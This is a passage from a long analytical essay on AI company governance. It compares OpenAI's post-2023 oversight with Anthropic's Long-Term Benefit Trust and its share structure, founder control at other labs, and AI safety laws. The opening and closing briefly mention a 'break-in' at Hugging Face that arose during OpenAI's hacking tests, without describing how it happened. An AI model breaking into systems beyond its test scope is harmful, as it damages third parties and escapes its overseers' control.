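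A veto over releases could not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during testing. The committee's authority also covers development, so it could have ordered the tests to stop, but only if it had known about them. The directors of 2023 were also limited by what they knew. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. They could easily get some, because the California memorandum requires the company to lend the Foundation the people it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides.

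### What did Musk v. Altman decide?

The May 2026 verdict found that Musk had sued too late, and it settled very little about OpenAI's governance. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy had also argued that no evidence showed Musk had attached conditions to his donations. The court did not have to decide whether she was right, or whether OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its charitable purpose. It also did not decide whether the restructuring was fair to the nonprofit or whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

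The verdict does not prevent the attorneys general from acting, since neither was a party to the case. California reserved all its rights in the memorandum, and the San Francisco Superior Court will hear any dispute over it. If OpenAI took away the committee's power to halt a release, Bonta or a successor could ask that court to enforce the memorandum, which had no equivalent in 2023.

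## How does Anthropic protect its mission, and would the protection hold?

Anthropic had designed most of its protection before OpenAI's crisis. In 2021 its founders wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for the company's first large funding round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. When the company closed its third round in May 2023, it changed its charter and replaced the committee with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic introduced the first trustees that September, two months before OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman.

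The original Trust therefore cannot be a response to the dismissal, although later additions could be. In 2026 the trustees gained the right to elect four of seven directors, and Anthropic gave its founders a controlling vote on most other matters and its employees a vote on a few. The timing doesn't prove a link. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes would help protect the founders from outside shareholders, but outside shareholders did not defeat OpenAI's board. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked "who actually gets to say no?" in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, which compared the company's structure with the OpenAI crisis.

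### How the Trust works

The Trust has five seats. The trustees own no Anthropic shares apart from the Class T stock that the Trust holds for them. This stock carries the right to elect and remove certain directors but no claim on profits. It has consisted of a single share since September 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

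Anthropic introduced the right in stages. Its outside lawyers explained on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The board now has seven seats, and the trustees elect four. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that outside checks matter more once its products affect many people.

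The trust is legally a "purpose trust", which pursues a purpose and has no beneficiaries in the usual sense. The trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic balance investors' returns, the interests of the people it affects, and the responsible development of AI. Directors of a public benefit corporation must strike the same balance, and it doesn't require the trustees to put safety first. OpenAI's directors had a clearer instruction in 2023, which was to put the mission before everything else.

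The trustees do not need to sit on the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. If they think a model is too dangerous to release, they can tell the managers so and elect directors who agree with them.

| | OpenAI's board, November 2023 | Anthropic's Trust, November 2026 |
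|---|---|---|
| Who chooses new members | The directors | The trustees, after telling a committee of Anthropic's board |
| Company executives among the members | Three of six | None |
| Financial stakes in the business | A minority of directors could hold them | None |
| Power over the chief executive | Could dismiss him directly | Elects four of the seven directors who could |
| Right to information | Directors' ordinary right to inspect records | A contract with the company, with exceptions |
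| Can investors end the arrangement? | No | Yes, with a large enough majority |

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can block important company decisions. This goes further than Anthropic's 2023 description, which gave the trustees a right to advance notice of certain major steps. An earlier charter, for example, gave them five calendar days' notice before Anthropic sold or transferred shares with at least half of the votes. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice of a change of control.

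According to the lawyers, the trustees have a right to request any information or resources they reasonably need. The company can refuse to protect customers' confidential information, or if the cost would clearly outweigh the benefit. A written right like this would have been useful to OpenAI's outside directors, although Anthropic's trustees still have to know what to ask for.

Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on reappointment. Zinner (*Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026) reports that the existing trustees make appointments by majority vote. A trustee who wants to confront Anthropic's managers therefore has to keep the confidence of the other trustees, who can let the appointment lapse within a year. This protects the company from a single reckless trustee, but it also makes it harder for a trustee to act on a valid concern that the others don't yet share.

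### Who sits in the seats?

Accounts of Anthropic's board from April and October 2026 differ because Jay Kreps left in between. On 14 April, Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan and that Trust appointees were now a majority of the board. The other Trust appointees were Kreps, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell. In late October, Kreps's seat was still empty, and Trust appointees were three of the six directors. The other three were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, and Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital, whom investors had elected.

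Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, asked whether the Trust really elects a majority of the board, as Anthropic had promised it would by September 2027, and answered "Kinda." Part of the doubt is about which earlier directors count as the Trust's own choices. Liddell, for instance, is listed as one based on an inference by loops.

The Trust's majority could probably have come sooner. A commenter on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an AI Lab Watch post about a charter its author obtained from Delaware, looked up the rule. The final stage would begin on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The commenter also wrote that the company had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024. If the board had made the determination that month, the final stage would have started by July 2025. Zinner dates the right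 to elect four directors to February 2026. The charter may have counted the money differently, but its wording let the board influence when it would lose its majority to the Trust.

The trustees have also been slow to use the powers they had. According to the same post, they had not replaced Jason Matheny, who left in December 2023, or Paul Christiano, who left the following April, and had left a seat on Anthropic's board unfilled. A vacancy of a few months could decide the outcome of a dispute with the chief executive, though it is harmless in a quiet year.

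### The kill switch

A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can change or end the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe" and explains that a new arrangement is unlikely to be right on the first try. The required majority grows as the trustees gain power, on the theory that later the company will need fewer corrections and the stakes will be higher.

Fortune (2026) reported that Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic a better model than OpenAI because it gives investors this way out. If trustees ever elected directors who wanted to wreck the company for a cause, investors could stop them. That may also make investors more willing to put money in.

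AI Lab Watch reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The post argues that stockholders can apparently overrule the Trust on terms that outsiders cannot read, so Anthropic has not shown that the trustees could do anything the stockholders dislike.

Fried and Reiter have in mind trustees who misjudge a situation badly, while AI Lab Watch has in mind trustees who are right about a danger and cost investors a lot of money. Requiring a large majority is good protection when stockholders disagree with one another, but much weaker when a safety decision hurts all of them at once. Anthropic says it needs the Trust for these decisions.

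Calling the Trust "powerless" is still too strong. The trustees can elect a director without asking the stockholders, and organising a large majority of stockholders takes time. The charter that AI Lab Watch obtained also gave the Trust more protection than the post's author had expected. Any amendment that changed the Trust's rights needed approval from at least 75% of the directors as well as a high vote of stockholders. On a board of seven that means six directors, so any two of the Trust's directors could have blocked it. The author also withdrew, at least provisionally, a worry about long-standing stockholders being able to go to court to enforce the Trust's rules. An independent adviser had told the author that this is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the rules.

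The weak point was the trust agreement, a contract separate from the charter. In early October 2026, loops found that the charter by then had no provision for stockholders to override the Trust, and that even converting the Trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the trustees' consent. The stockholders' power to override the Trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement, so nobody outside the company could say how large a majority an override needed or whose shares counted.

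### What Anthropic added when it went public

Anthropic filed for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026 and completed it on 20 November. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock. Two of them, Class T and Class F, consist of a single share each and carry control of the company.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
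| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| A | The public, staff and founders | The other 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors, and the founders' 50.1% of that vote now lets them fill those seats by themselves. They decide by majority how to cast the 50.1%. If they cannot agree, it follows the ordinary shareholders' vote. The founders lose the 50.1% if fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company for 90 days. Lichtenberg notes that each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, so together they hold more than 50.1% of the general vote.

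The founders' share changes how the kill switch works, if their votes count towards it. Ordinary shareholders have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they could not reach any large majority without the founders, who would be a strong defence against an angry stock market. But the founders would also need surprisingly little help to end the Trust themselves. If the threshold were 75% of the general vote, they would need about half of the ordinary votes. At 85% they would need 70%. (Both thresholds are invented for illustration.)

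*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust "with the employees". On that reading, the founders need the employees' support, which gives employees a say that public investors lack.

One way this could happen is through a single board seat. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch report, one of the Trust's four directors is a "designated" director. If the trustees elect that person, or remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to an employee vote. The trustees can therefore freely choose only three directors, the same number as the founders, and the majority depends on a fourth whom management can ask the staff to reject.

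Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that nominating committee. Nasdaq, where the shares trade, normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder controls most of the votes for directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board and is using the exemption to put her on the committee. The Trust's power therefore lets Anthropic's president help review one of the Trust's choices, even though its trustees are supposed to be independent of management. The trustees must also give this committee advance notice of new trustees.

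There are innocent reasons for such an arrangement. Four part-time trustees might misjudge a candidate, and Daniela Amodei knows the company far better than they do. The committee also cannot reject anyone by itself, since the employees decide. But she is the sister of the chief executive, whom the candidate would oversee, and an independent director could have done the same job.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell. Both owe their seats to the Trust rather than to the founders. Neither has a background in AI safety. OpenAI's equivalent committee can halt a release by itself, whereas at Anthropic the surest way for directors to stop one is a vote of the whole board.

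Once the founders' special share has gone, the board will divide into three groups of about equal size, with one group up for election each year. Reuters notes that companies once favoured such boards as a defence against hostile takeovers. This adds little protection as long as the trustees elect a majority, because a hostile buyer could not win those seats anyway. It would matter more if the Trust ended too, because a buyer would then need at least two annual elections to take over the board.

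Without the founders' share, the trustees would be the most powerful people at Anthropic. Mowshowitz expects that they would then run the company, which does not reassure him because the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

### Has the Trust ever stopped anything?

The trustees' publicly visible actions are mostly appointments. They also wrote a closing commentary for Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), so they have a regular place to address the public. Later reports will show whether they ever use it to disagree with the managers.

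Anthropic's most visible act of caution so far came ten days after the listing. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay is a real sacrifice for a company with impatient new shareholders, and it goes somewhat against Mowshowitz's October reading of the filing, that Anthropic would not slow down without the rest of the industry. But it is not evidence that the Trust works, because nobody needs to overrule a chief executive who chooses to wait, and the announcement does not show whether trustees or directors had pressed for the delay.

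### Counting the votes

Suppose that the directors elected by the Trust want to dismiss the chief executive and the other three directors support him.

| Situation | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four Trust directors agree | 4 | 3 | He is out |
| One Trust seat is empty | 3 | 3 | He stays |
| One Trust seat is empty and he keeps out of the meeting | 3 | 2 | He is out |
| All four seats are full, but one Trust director disagrees | 3 | 4 | He stays |

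The trustees' directors, with four of seven seats, hold 57% of the votes, which is enough for an ordinary decision. It would not always have been enough under earlier versions of Anthropic's charter. According to loops, certain matters needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the director elected by investors. The trustees' directors would have fallen just short with four of seven seats, and also with three of five (60%), the majority Anthropic first planned for the Trust. In either case, they would have needed one more vote, or the investors' director. A confidential agreement listed these matters, so outsiders could not tell whether dismissing a chief executive was among them. The rule was no longer in the charter by October 2026, although investors may have kept similar rights in another unpublished contract.

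An empty board seat does the most harm in decisions about products. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trustees had left a seat empty and the board split three to three over whether to delay a model or release it, Dario Amodei could therefore have released it, and the trustees would have lost the vote because of the vacancy.

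The tie-break matters less in a vote to dismiss the chief executive, because he clearly has a conflict of interest over his own job and a tied motion fails anyway. His sister arguably has a conflict too. If both stayed out of the meeting and the other four attended, the vote would be 3–1.

The trustees can elect a new director themselves and replace one who has lost their confidence, a remedy that OpenAI's evenly split board lacked in 2023. If the empty or disputed seat is the designated one, however, they must first go through the nominating committee, and the chief executive's sister will very likely tell him about it.

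### Would the events of 2023 turn out differently at Anthropic?

Suppose that in 2027 a senior researcher tells Hastings, Anthropic's lead independent director, that the chief executive has repeatedly misled the board about safety tests. The Trust's directors come to believe the allegation and want to remove the chief executive.

Anthropic's structure helps only modestly with finding out the facts. The two directors on the safety and risk committee have a natural reason to ask for test records, and the trustees can request documents under their contract. But the directors who would have to vote have other work, and they would still need their own lawyers to interview people with first-hand knowledge.

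At OpenAI, four directors had to keep a secret. The four directors at Anthropic could also act alone, but they would be wise to consult the trustees, who can remove them. With four or five trustees involved, eight or nine people would know, roughly doubling the chance of a leak. But one of them might ask whether the evidence is second-hand, which nobody seems to have done firmly enough in October 2023.

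If all four agree, they have the votes to dismiss the chief executive. But unlike OpenAI's board, they cannot also remove him as a director. In an ordinary Delaware company only stockholders can remove a director, and the founders control the vote for his seat. He would lose his job but stay on the board, with access to its papers and two likely allies.

Anthropic is now a listed company, so it must report a chief executive's departure within four business days. It also generally may not tell favoured investors first, unless they promise to keep the news confidential. Directors who dismissed a chief executive would therefore find it harder to make the early calls to large investors that might have helped OpenAI. The share price would move within minutes, before the directors had spoken to the staff. They could still prepare a good explanation, and the trustees could add their own. A statement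 by Ben Bernanke that he had seen the evidence would carry more weight than anything OpenAI's directors could offer, though it might not persuade a young engineer.

The Trust leaves the risk of losing staff almost unchanged. Anthropic's researchers can resign as easily as OpenAI's could, and an employee deciding whether to leave would still mostly be guessing what everybody else will do. The listing helps a little, because employees who can sell shares on any trading day aren't waiting for one large payout, though the value of their shares would still fall.

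The danger may be worse in another respect. OpenAI's board had one co-founder, Sutskever, on its side for about three days. Anthropic's seven co-founders own their controlling share together, and two of them are siblings. If most of the seven opposed the dismissal, the staff would have an obvious group to follow out of the company.

Investors could not force Anthropic to give in by withholding money, even for a year. The IPO brought in about $117 billion after costs, Zinner reports, while $70.7 billion of the company's contractual commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Amazon owned 14.6% after the listing and Google 13.4%, but their Class N shares gave them no vote on who sat on the board. OpenAI was in a clearly weaker position in 2023, when it had received only part of the money Microsoft had promised.

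The same partners still have a lot of informal power. Five of the seven companies that bought shares in the private sale alongside the IPO already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through others. Their contracts cover what happens if Anthropic misses a payment or a delivery is late. Zinner rightly adds that having such rights does not mean a supplier has used them to pressure the company. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also run the data centres that departing researchers would need. Amazon's stake was worth over $200 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing. That is a strong reason to keep Anthropic together, but Microsoft also had a large stake in OpenAI when it offered jobs to OpenAI's staff.

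Three of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats. Anthropic's directors would have more protection, because neither the founders nor public shareholders can vote out a director elected by the Trust. If Hastings resigned under pressure, the trustees could elect a replacement the same day. Public shareholders with at least $2 million worth of shares (about 22,500 at the closing price on 20 November) can now sue over how the directors balance profit and mission, but such a case would probably fail against well-informed directors with nothing to gain.

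The protection could fail at the designated seat. Suppose the director in it resigns and the trustees elect a replacement who supports the dismissal. The nominating committee refuses to approve the choice, so the employees vote. If they feel as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, when 97% signed a letter against their board, they will reject the trustees' candidate. The board is then tied three to three, and the trustees can regain their majority only by naming someone the staff will accept. Anthropic's employees might therefore be able to overrule the directors by voting, without having to threaten to destroy the company as OpenAI's employees did.

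## What did other AI companies and safety advocates conclude?

Two people central to the 2023 dismissal later founded their own AI companies. Ilya Sutskever, who voted to dismiss Altman, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Mira Murati, whom the directors named as his replacement, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Gioino cites Fried and Reiter's observation that neither company adopted mission guardians.

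That is weak evidence that the two founders drew a lesson from the crisis. Fried and Reiter found only three companies that had ever had such guardians, so even before November 2023 anyone would have expected two more founders to do without them. Neither Sutskever nor Murati is known to have given the crisis as a reason.

### Founders with the last word

Murati's reported arrangement is close to the opposite of OpenAI's. According to documents for potential investors seen by The Information, she had a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes combined, plus one. With five other directors, she would have six votes out of eleven. If Altman had held such a vote in November 2023, he and Brockman would have defeated the dismissal by seven votes to four.

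Murati could therefore refuse to sell the company, block the firing of executives and decide their pay, according to Palazzolo in *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage*. Garfinkle (2025) relays in *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* that the founding team's shares would also carry 100 times the votes of ordinary ones. At that ratio, founders who own 1% of the shares can outvote the holders of the other 99%. These terms were on offer while the company was still raising the money, so the final ones may differ.

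Thinking Machines declined to comment, and the investors Garfinkle interviewed attributed the terms to competition to fund star founders. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures said the special vote stops investors from gradually taking over a board as they gain seats in each funding round. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures argued that investors risk little, because a company like Microsoft would probably pay a billion or two just to hire the team. Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff may have made that easier to believe, but Butler was explaining why investors might accept the terms, not why Murati wanted them. Another investor, Nnamdi Okike, thought the arrangement would stay rare because it "invalidates the core function of the board".

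A vote like Murati's protects a founder from directors but doesn't stop staff from resigning. In January 2026 several senior people left Thinking Machines, including two co-founders who went back to OpenAI. Fried and Reiter cite a news report of this "wave of defections".

Safe Superintelligence has not disclosed who sits on its board or how its founders and investors share the votes. Fortune (2024) quotes the founders' opening statement that "our team, investors, and business model are all aligned", with "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". They were trying to avoid a conflict between profit and safety by choosing sympathetic investors and not rushing out products. That may work, but OpenAI's investors had also agreed in writing that the mission came first, and many of them still campaigned for Altman's return. Outsiders cannot tell who could hold Safe Superintelligence's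 founders to their promise if money ran short.

### xAI and Google DeepMind

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a status similar to a Delaware public benefit corporation. The Decoder reported that this status required xAI to publish a yearly report on its effects on the public. In May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, xAI gave up the status without publicity, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays a CNBC report based on state records. A year later, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI as a public benefit corporation. Musk's reason is unclear, and nothing connects the decision to Altman's dismissal.

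xAI now belongs to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk holds 85.1% of SpaceX's votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). In SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a preliminary document for its stock market listing, the company explains that Musk elects a majority of the board through a special class of shares. Only holders of those shares can remove him. In a letter of protest quoted by Fortune (2026), fund overseers pointed out that he can lose his job only if he votes against himself. Axios also reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, so a company with mission guardians now depends partly on a supplier whose owner answers to nobody.

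DeepMind's founders tried to get independent oversight years before the OpenAI crisis. When Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, it promised them an ethics board, but it never published the members' names. The founders then negotiated for a separate legal structure, at one point modelled on a nonprofit, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that a group of mostly senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

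DeepMind's founders should have secured the powers they wanted before selling to Google. They were still asking for them years after the sale, when Google owned the laboratory, paid for its research, and had little reason to agree. Ben & Jerry's directors got their powers in writing before Unilever bought the company, and could at least go to court over them.

| Company | Who has the last word | Link to November 2023 |
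|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Not public | None stated |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Murati, on the reported terms | None stated; investors point to competition for founders |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | None stated |
| Google DeepMind | Google, whose co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin control most of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet | None; Google ended the talks in 2021 |

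Founder control isn't necessarily bad for safety. Murati or Musk could postpone a dangerous model for a year without investors overruling them, though nobody could stop them from releasing it either.

Fried and Reiter expect any company that installs guardians to give investors a kill switch, as Anthropic did. Fried doubts that many companies will install guardians. He told Gioino that somebody might copy Anthropic's structure if it works for 10 or 15 years, and that needing the trustees' agreement can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. That drawback alone would deter most founders, even if OpenAI's board had never dismissed anyone.

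### Toner and McCauley's case against self-governance

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who lost their seats, argued in The Economist on 26 May 2024 that AI companies must not govern themselves. They had once believed that OpenAI could, but their experience convinced them that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted*, 2024). They added that Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff were bad signs for OpenAI's experiment in self-governance.

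They asked governments to create "effective regulatory frameworks now". They also warned that badly designed laws could burden small companies and protect the early leaders from competition, and said legislators should therefore write the rules independently of the big AI companies. As a reason for that worry, Business Insider mentions that a month earlier the US Department of Homeland Security had set up a 22-member board to advise on AI safety, whose members included Altman and the chief executives of Nvidia and Alphabet.

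Toner also made more specific proposals. According to OODA Loop, she used a TED talk to call for an AI incident reporting system and outside auditors, so that companies "aren't just grading their own homework".

The article's conclusion is broader than its evidence. Toner and McCauley generalised from one company, where they and two colleagues had dismissed Sam Altman with little checking and almost no explanation. A better-prepared board might have upheld its decision, and OpenAI would then look like an example of self-governance working. Their point about the pressure is better supported, because OpenAI's structure protected its mission better than nearly any other company's and the directors still gave way within five days.

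OpenAI's new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied in the same magazine four days later. They repeated WilmerHale's finding that concerns about product safety had not led to Altman's dismissal. They also rejected the former directors' description of him, writing that in "six months of nearly daily contact" they had found him "highly forthcoming", according to Kachwala (2024), in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*.

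This is real evidence, because Taylor and Summers saw far more of Altman in those months than Toner and McCauley usually had. But Altman had just been reinstated after a dismissal over concerns about his candour, and he was waiting for an investigation to finish, so he had a strong incentive to behave well.

Taylor and Summers also answered the complaint that the old board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months (Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024)). That explains why nobody at OpenAI thought the launch important enough to mention, but since ChatGPT became the company's main product, it doesn't show that the directors could rely on managers to recognise what was important.

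The two sides seemed to agree on regulation. Taylor and Summers wrote that OpenAI supported "effective regulation of artificial general intelligence". But that August, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes and made them liable if they did not. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued in a letter that such rules should come from the federal government. A company can honestly favour regulation and still oppose a particular bill, but Congress was not close to passing a comparable one.

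### From board seats to outside enforcement

Before the crisis, safety advocates tried to influence OpenAI from inside, starting with Holden Karnofsky's seat on the board. Afterwards, many of them looked for rules that would still apply if friendly directors lost a vote or their seats.

**Protection for whistleblowers.** Calls for protection began with OpenAI's exit agreements, which discouraged former employees from criticising the company. The safety researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave up his equity rather than sign one, according to Fortune (2024), then helped to organise the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter called for voluntary promises from companies, some of which California's SB 1047 would have made law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models.

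**Disclosure laws.** Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended more transparency and whistleblower protection. That September he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and follow them, and has no equivalent of SB 1047's liability rules. Several of its requirements relate directly to what OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023.

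| Duty under SB 53 | Would it have helped the directors in 2023? |
|---|---|
| Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model | Somewhat. Skipping a review promised in the plan would have broken the law |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days | Probably not. No known incident was serious enough |
| Do not punish staff who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger | Somewhat. Safety staff could have spoken with less fear for their jobs |
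| Run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with directors every quarter | Yes, for serious dangers and breaches of the law |

The last duty is the most useful to an outside director, because the reports must reach the board even if the chief executive doesn't want them to. An executive accused in a report need not receive it. But the law would not have covered the ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, or what Altman told Sutskever about McCauley. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It protects only employees whose work involves these risks, so an engineer on another team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

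The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, although a public lawsuit by the attorney general could hurt more. The strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company such as Safe Superintelligence, which planned to do research without the distraction of products, could build a very powerful model and stay below that threshold.

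New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027 and will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

The campaign to preserve nonprofit control of OpenAI won the clearest victory, because OpenAI gave up its plan to end that control. But OpenAI still removed the cap on investors' profits and narrowed the directors' duty to put the mission first.

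The campaign worked because charity law already gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware power over OpenAI. Advocates could not have used the same method at xAI or Google, which have no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect.

In 2025 OpenAI also served subpoenas on several nonprofits that had opposed the restructuring. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the nonprofit Encode, said the company had demanded his private messages about SB 53, a bill Encode sponsored. Kwon replied that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding its opponents, since Encode had supported Musk's side in the lawsuit. Whatever OpenAI's motive, a small charity has to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena, which might discourage other charities from getting involved.

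Advocates have not given up on board seats altogether, as Paul Christiano's move to the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026 shows. A director can still ask for more tests on a particular model at short notice, and no law yet lets a California official do that.

### Are legislators any better placed than directors?

Fried and Reiter accept much of the usual objection to regulation, that legislators are slow and know less than the people inside a company. They write that the government has "limited ability to regulate this quickly evolving technology", and see this as a reason why guardians inside AI companies might benefit society.

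The record supports the complaint about speed. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and its weaker successor took effect almost two years later. Meanwhile, the leading companies replaced their best models several times. OpenAI's directors needed about a month to decide and a day to act. But their decision lasted less than five days, and a slow law may achieve more if it stays in force.

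The complaint that government officials know too little is weaker. Directors could know far more than legislators, but OpenAI's outside directors depended on managers for most of what they knew. An official with legal powers can demand documents and penalise false answers, while a director who suspects the chief executive has to ask the chief executive's staff. But regulators need experts who can understand the documents, and AI companies can pay those experts much more.

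The industry influence that Toner and McCauley warned about may be the more serious problem. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was one of the three leaders of Newsom's expert group before he became an Anthropic trustee and then one of the company's executives. There is no sign that his later jobs affected the group's report, but few people understand AI policy well, and AI companies want to hire them. Companies and investors can also spend heavily on elections. In August 2025, Greg Brockman and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, the lead investor in Thinking Machines, were among those backing a political group that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter AI regulation. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so even the laws advocates have won are not secure.

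Fried and Reiter's best argument for outside rules is that if only one or two companies have guardians, "unguarded" rivals will rush to take the profitable opportunities that the guarded ones give up. Suppose a company's directors hold back a dangerous capability for six months, but a rival is only two months behind and releases its own version as soon as it can. The delay protects the public for two months at most. If the rival has already caught up, the delay doesn't protect the public at all, and the company loses customers.

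Anthropic's own policy shows this pressure. Fried and Reiter cite a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report that the company had previously paused work on a model that could be classified as dangerous, but now said it would stop doing so if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. Competition does not rule out restraint altogether, because Anthropic delayed its next model that November without waiting for its rivals.

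A law applies to AI companies whether or not they have safeguards of their own. It also gives engineers less reason to leave over a safety rule if their new employer has to follow the same one. But a law helps only where it can be enforced. California can regulate OpenAI, Google and xAI, but it has little power over a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek, which Fried and Reiter list among the competitors catching up with OpenAI.

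The argument about rivals also does not apply to every danger. If directors had stopped OpenAI's hacking tests in time, they would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, whatever Google or xAI was doing. Directors at a single company can prevent many of that company's own accidents, even though they can do little about a capability that everyone is about to have.
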